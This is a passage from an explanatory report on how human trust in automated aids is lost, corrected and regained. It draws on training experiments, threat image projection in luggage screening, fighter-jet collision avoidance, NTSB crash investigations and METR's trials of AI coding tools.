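The overall difference is barely statistically significant, and nearly all of it comes from the students who saw five correct diagnoses between the two errors. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students who hadn't seen an earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, as did two who had, which is no evidence that the protection lasted. How students checked the aid is a better sign that it did. Over the longer sessions, those who saw an early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to confirm each diagnosis, compared with 92% for those who didn't, and this difference didn't shrink noticeably.

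Trust, by contrast, fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, while checking stayed high. This is close to ideal for a trainer, because the students regained most of their trust without becoming careless. People don't always respond this way. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which an AI's errors lowered people's stated trust in it more than their reliance on it.

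Even thorough checking doesn't always reveal an error. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other five had opened all of them, but four of these students could not correctly recall what they had seen. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". In their first experiment, only the students who caught a wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading. So people required to check a fixed share of outputs will find fewer errors than the number of checks implies, and training may have to teach them what a contradiction looks like.

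Failure training can also create under-trust. A trainee who sees an aid miss two faults in ten may conclude that it is 80% reliable, when it really misses one in a thousand. The space capsule students were unlikely to stay mistaken in this way, because the aid kept offering diagnoses whether or not they trusted it. But if people can switch a controller off, those with little experience of it might stop using it after a staged failure, like the earlier user who gave up on a good aid after one failure. It is safer to stage failures after people have seen the system work for a while, and then to tell them how often such failures really happen.

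### Planted errors and hidden tests

The effect of training may fade, so some employers keep testing people on the job. The standard example is airport security, where screeners hardly ever see a bomb in X-ray images of luggage, so a screener who has stopped looking properly gets almost no sign of the lapse. Schwaninger and Wales describe threat image projection, which several airports use to insert pictures of dangerous objects into X-ray images of real bags. They trace the principle to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed the efficiency of radar operators and industrial inspectors in 1964.

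The method tests screeners, but a designer could adapt it for people who use an automated aid. The user in the earlier example checks 5% of an aid's outputs, 2% of which are wrong, and so takes 1,000 uses on average to find an error. If the software plants an error in one of every 100 outputs and reveals each planted error the user accepts, the user will learn of the first one after about 100 uses.

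Designers can plant errors in an aid's output to show users how many errors they are likely to miss. The planted errors aren't evidence about the aid itself, but the share that users miss can help them correct their estimate of its error rate. For example, a user might, in the long run, find real errors in 0.1% of outputs and catch one planted error in 20. If real errors are equally hard to catch, the user is finding only one in 20 of those too, so the true error rate is about 20 times 0.1%, or 2%. A user who had assumed that every unchecked output was fine could use this calculation to find out how wrong they were.

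The calculation fails if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. If a check exposes every planted error but only half of the real ones, the user will estimate an error rate of 1% instead of 2%, and may be more certain of it than before. Luggage screening has the same problem. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of images that represents the objects screeners have to find, and allowing for how difficult each image is. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger add that some images look artificial after a threat is inserted, which could undermine the method. A screener who learns to recognise badly inserted pictures may score well without getting better at finding real threats.

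The scores are also imprecise without a lot of data. A screener who finds 40 of 50 planted objects scores 80%, but their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. With one planted error per 100 outputs, the user who catches one planted error in 20 would need about 40,000 uses to catch 20 of them. In practice, only a large team that pooled its results could estimate an aid's error rate this way.

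Planted errors address over-trust but could make under-trust worse if users blame the aid for them. They also interrupt work, and someone has to make sure that none takes effect. A false object in an X-ray image is easy to remove, but a deliberate mistake by the pump controller would spoil real milk. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment in which researchers embedded invented content in a writing task with an AI assistant and measured whether people copied or corrected it. This is easy to do in a laboratory but harder to justify in a document that a customer is waiting for.

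A hidden test with a known answer avoids some of these problems. The designer gives the aid a real case that experts have already settled, instead of inserting a mistake, and shows the user both the aid's answer and the correct one. The aid's successes and failures on such cases are real evidence of its reliability, so this could correct under-trust as well as over-trust. It wouldn't work for a user who has switched the aid off unless the software kept running the tests in the background. The settled cases would also have to resemble the unsettled ones, but they may be easier because easy cases may be the ones experts can most readily settle.

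### Apologies, promises and explanations

After a failure, a system can display an apology, promise to do better or explain what went wrong. These messages mainly address under-trust and require almost no resources, but experiments on them have had mixed results. Among the studies surveyed by Wischnewski and colleagues, one found that apologies regained more trust than denying the error, another found that explanations and promises to make no more errors worked better than apologies alone, and two found that apologies had no effect. Some evidence suggests that an apology works best when it expresses regret. People also seem to judge a human-like system more kindly if its message admits the mistake, and a machine-like one more kindly if its message attributes the mistake to something else.

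These messages can work even when they are false. A controller that is still faulty can give the same apology as one that a technician has fixed. The survey also cites a study by Esterwood and Robert in which repair messages generally didn't change how capable people thought a robot was, though they improved people's opinion of its goodwill and integrity. If trust means an estimate of reliability, as it does for Okamura and Yamada, the messages barely affected it. An operator who feels better about a controller but still expects it to fail four times in ten has no reason to turn it on.

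Repair messages could still help indirectly. If an apology persuades the pump operator to use the controller again, the operator will see how it performs, just as they would in a compulsory trial. But one good run won't be enough, and a promise is risky because the next failure will break it.

An explanation can do more if it contains facts about the fault. "The technician replaced the flow sensor last night" is evidence, because it gives the operator a reason to set aside the ten runs they remember. Suppose the operator thinks there is an 80% chance that the repair worked, which would make the controller 95% reliable, and a 20% chance that it is still 60% reliable. They should then expect it to get 88% of runs right, which is better than their own 80%, and turn it on immediately. Any confidence in the repair above about 57% would justify turning it on. One maintenance notice could therefore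 have the same effect as 11 good runs in a row. If the notice were wrong, the operator would soon find out, because the controller would be running.

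## What happens with systems in everyday use

People may use a system at work or on the road for years. They hear what colleagues think of it, read about it in the news, and sometimes have no say in whether it runs. All of this could give them evidence that laboratory participants never get. But researchers can't control what these users see, and often don't know how reliable the system was.

### A system that waits in the background

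Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out under high g-forces. The US Air Force and its partners developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) to prevent this, and F-16s now carry it. When the system detects an imminent collision, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. It activates automatically, but pilots can switch it off, so its use still depends on their trust.

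On most flights the system does nothing. A pilot may never need rescuing, but would soon notice if the system kept taking the controls for no reason. Suppose a pilot needs rescuing once in 5,000 flights and the system intervenes needlessly once in 500. The pilot would see ten needless interventions for every rescue, and might well switch the system off before the first rescue, even if it would have caught every real emergency.

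The developers therefore measured how long the system could wait. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. An automatic recovery doesn't annoy pilots if it starts after they would have pulled up themselves, and it works if it starts while the aircraft can still clear the ground. The developers called the time between these two limits the nuisance budget.

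Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots with extensive experience of Auto-GCAS. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work. Testing it was their job, so they didn't have to trust it before using it, like an operator whose supervisor orders a trial of the pump controller.

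Ordinary squadron pilots don't have that job. Lyons and colleagues recommend letting users experience such a system in action, and pilots can also learn from each other. News of a rescue should spread easily because the pilot survives to describe it. People usually hear about a system's crashes and not its successes, so this is a rare case in which hearsay could correct under-trust. But pilots can't learn from rescue stories how often the system fails to act, because a pilot may not survive such a failure.

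Over-trust is also a risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who think Auto-GCAS will always save them may fly more aggressively. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as the system gets close to intervening. The test pilots liked them, but a pilot could also use them to judge how much room was left to descend. The interviews can't show whether anyone does this. They also covered only people who had tested the system, who may have had more reason to trust it than a pilot new to it.

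### Drivers who stop watching the road

Some cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves, but need a driver to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated several fatal crashes in which the driver wasn't watching.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026) describes a crash in San Antonio, Texas, on a February night in 2024. A Ford using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free system, hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. The road was lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. A driver further ahead had swerved around it. The Ford's driver had been looking at the navigation screen for directions to a charging station, and his last glance at the road lasted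 0.2 seconds. NTSB concluded that he was distracted and relied too much on the automation.

The driver had bought the car new and it had covered more than 11,000 miles. The NTSB took the mileage as a sign that he knew the car and the system, and ruled out inexperience as a factor in the crash. It inferred complacency from how he behaved just before the crash and from evidence that he understood the system's limits. It did not establish that months of trouble-free driving had made him complacent, and the mileage alone doesn't show how often he had used the automation or whether it had ever gone wrong.

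He would have learned little about this hazard even from a long record of good driving. Above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control doesn't slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason is dangerous. The owner's manual contains warnings about the cruise control but doesn't mention this limit. A driver could watch the car slow down for moving traffic every day and never learn that it would drive straight at a parked car at 75 mph. The pump operator who practises with water and then switches to cream makes the same mistake of relying on experience from different conditions.

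The driver killed in another crash had probably seen the same fault on earlier drives. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes the crash of a Tesla in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. The car's Autopilot system steered it out of its lane and into the space between the motorway and an exit, where it hit a barrier at about 71 mph. The driver's family and a friend said Autopilot had steered towards that spot many times. In a month of data from his morning drives, investigators found two occasions when Autopilot had steered left in what appeared to be the same place. He had corrected it within two seconds both times.

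The second of these was four days before the crash. On the morning he died, a game was open on his phone, as it had been during every drive to work that week. The phone's logs don't show whether he was holding it, but the NTSB thought the game had probably distracted him, and again named overreliance as part of the cause.

The driver in this crash may have known about the fault and expected to catch it, as he had twice before. Those catches may even have reassured him, so a lack of evidence is a poor explanation for the crash. In Dikmen's survey of Tesla drivers, automation failures were common, but the drivers were comfortable dealing with them and trusted their cars a great deal. This resembles the laboratory finding that people partly forgive errors that do no harm. However, the survey covered people who were using the automation, most of them early adopters, so it would have missed anyone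 who had become frightened and stopped using it.

Assigning a person to watch the system doesn't solve the problem either. When an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the operator had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB partly blamed Uber, which had no adequate way of dealing with operators' complacency.

Crash investigations can't show how common such behaviour is, because investigators see only the drives that ended in a crash. Suppose nine in ten drivers with this kind of automation often look away, and so do nine in ten of those who crash. Investigators would find inattention behind nearly every crash, even though attentive drivers crashed at the same rate. Crashes also tend to have several causes. In the Philadelphia crash, the second in NTSB's 2026 report, the driver had drunk alcohol, was going about 27 mph over the limit and had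 probably been using her phone, so nobody can say how much her trust in the car mattered.

To find out whether drivers grow complacent, researchers would need data from people who didn't crash. Ford already collects some through a programme that records the mileage and time whenever a car in a random selection warns its driver to look at the road. If warnings per hour of automated driving rose steadily over a car's first 10,000 miles, and dropped for a while after each near miss, that would be good evidence that drivers watch the road less as their trust grows and watch more closely again after failures.

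### Alarms that don't hold attention

Warnings are meant to alert people who have stopped watching. They can lose their effect if most of them are false, which is one reason the Air Force wanted something better than the ground-collision warnings it had used before Auto-GCAS. Correct warnings can also fail to help, as happened in the two car crashes.

The San Antonio driver got two warnings with a sound and a message, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He later recalled no warnings. The car gives its first warning after the driver looks away for five seconds straight, and a brief glance at the road restarts the count. In the last five seconds he kept glancing up, and the software classified him as attentive. He may have responded to the warnings just enough to stop them. Similarly, people in the drone experiments could obey a cue without changing their minds about the drone.

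Tesla's system checked for hands on the wheel instead of eyes on the road. At the speed the Mountain View driver was going, it allowed three minutes without steering force before its first warning. During his last stretch on Autopilot, it showed him two visual warnings and sounded one alarm. For about a third of the time Autopilot was on during that trip, it detected no steering force from him.

Tesla later made the warnings come sooner, and the NTSB has recommended that Ford's system add up drivers' short glances away from the road over a longer period. Field evidence corrects over-trust in the sense that investigators work out what drivers missed, and manufacturers may then change the car. But this takes a serious crash and often years of work, and it doesn't necessarily change what any driver believes.

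### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

A tool may slow someone down without leaving any sign, whereas a crash is hard to miss. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial of AI programming tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 programmers did 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they were allowed to use AI on each task. When they were, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

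Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. If they wanted speed, this was over-trust in Okamura and Yamada's behavioural sense, because they used the tools when they would have worked faster without them. Some may have had other reasons to use AI, such as finding the work less tiring.

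These programmers had plenty of experience with unaided work, since they did about half of their tasks without AI. But they never saw the same task done both ways, and tasks differ a lot. Each person did about eight tasks with AI and eight without, taking two hours on average, so a 19% slowdown comes to about 20 minutes a task. If task times had a standard deviation of an hour and a half (an invented figure), the difference between a programmer's two averages would have a standard error of 45 minutes, so even a programmer who kept careful records couldn't have detected the slowdown. Becker and colleagues detected it by pooling everybody's tasks and allowing for how long each was likely to take.

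Evidence that weak should leave people close to their initial beliefs, and the programmers' estimate moved only from 24% to 20%.

The slowdown occurred with tools from early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. The table compares the results of both experiments.

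| Programmers | Tools | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them who returned | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

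If the figure for the returning programmers is roughly right, AI was by then saving them about as much time as they had wrongly thought it saved them earlier in the year. Their belief became accurate because the tools improved, and they didn't have to learn anything. Improvement had the opposite effect on the pump operator, whose correct belief went out of date when the controller got better.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) also suggests that AI now helps. It used data from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and found that the tools made programmers more productive. The firms' total output rose by less than the programmers' productivity, partly because colleagues who reviewed code written with AI agents took longer and asked for more changes. Programmers who judge an AI agent by how fast they finish their own part will therefore overrate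 it. But review also means that somebody checks the work however much the programmer trusts the AI, and this kind of fixed minimum of checking stops over-trust from hiding errors.

People's own estimates remain high. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast and increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Looking back, they put the increase in value for March 2025 at a factor of 1.3, although METR's first trial measured a slowdown at about that time. Both results can be true, because the survey covered different people and this estimate was of value, not speed. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

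METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking this is because they knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their estimates, though they may have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. If the first explanation is right, reading about a careful comparison corrected their estimates when months of using the tools had not.

Such comparisons are getting harder to make, because fewer people are willing to work without AI. Everyone used AI in METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), which compared people using Anthropic's Fable 5 model with people using its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. That is useful for judging the newer model, but it can't show how either group would have done without AI.

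### People who give up on a system

A programmer who noticed in early 2025 that an AI tool slowed them down would have been right to stop using it. If they stopped and haven't tried one since, they may now be in the pump operator's position. They are better placed than the operator in one way, because they can hardly avoid hearing that the tools have improved. METR's survey can't show whether that is enough to bring them back, because it asked each person only once. METR hopes to survey the same people again. To learn about under-trust, it would have to include people who had given up on AI and ask those who returned what had changed their minds.

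Comparing users with non-users at a single time wouldn't do much to show whether non-users trust AI too little. In METR's survey, people who used AI more also reported larger gains. Perhaps heavier users had learned what it could do by using it, while lighter users were missing out. But people whose work suits AI would also use it more, and people who gain little from it have good reason not to use it, so their low opinion of it might be correct.

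A better test would be to recruit people who had stopped using a tool and pay a random half of them to use the current version for a week. If more of the paid half than the unpaid half were using it months later, a lack of recent experience had probably kept them away.

Trials of a driverless pod at Jaguar Land Rover suggest that trust lost after a failure can recover with further rides, although the pod ran only at a test site and at about 6 mph or less. In the trials, reported in *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023), 25 people took nine rides of about four minutes each. On the fifth, the pod drove towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped about 15 centimetres short and lost power. Trust dropped sharply, but two rides later it was higher than before the failure. Another 25 people experienced the same failure on their first ride. Their trust fell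 by about as much, but took until around the seventh ride to recover.

By the ninth ride, the two groups trusted the pod equally. The groups were small and Proctor recruited them separately, so the difference in how fast their trust recovered is uncertain. Everyone kept riding because the trial required it, but outside a trial, a passenger whose pod nearly hit a wall on the first ride might not take a second.
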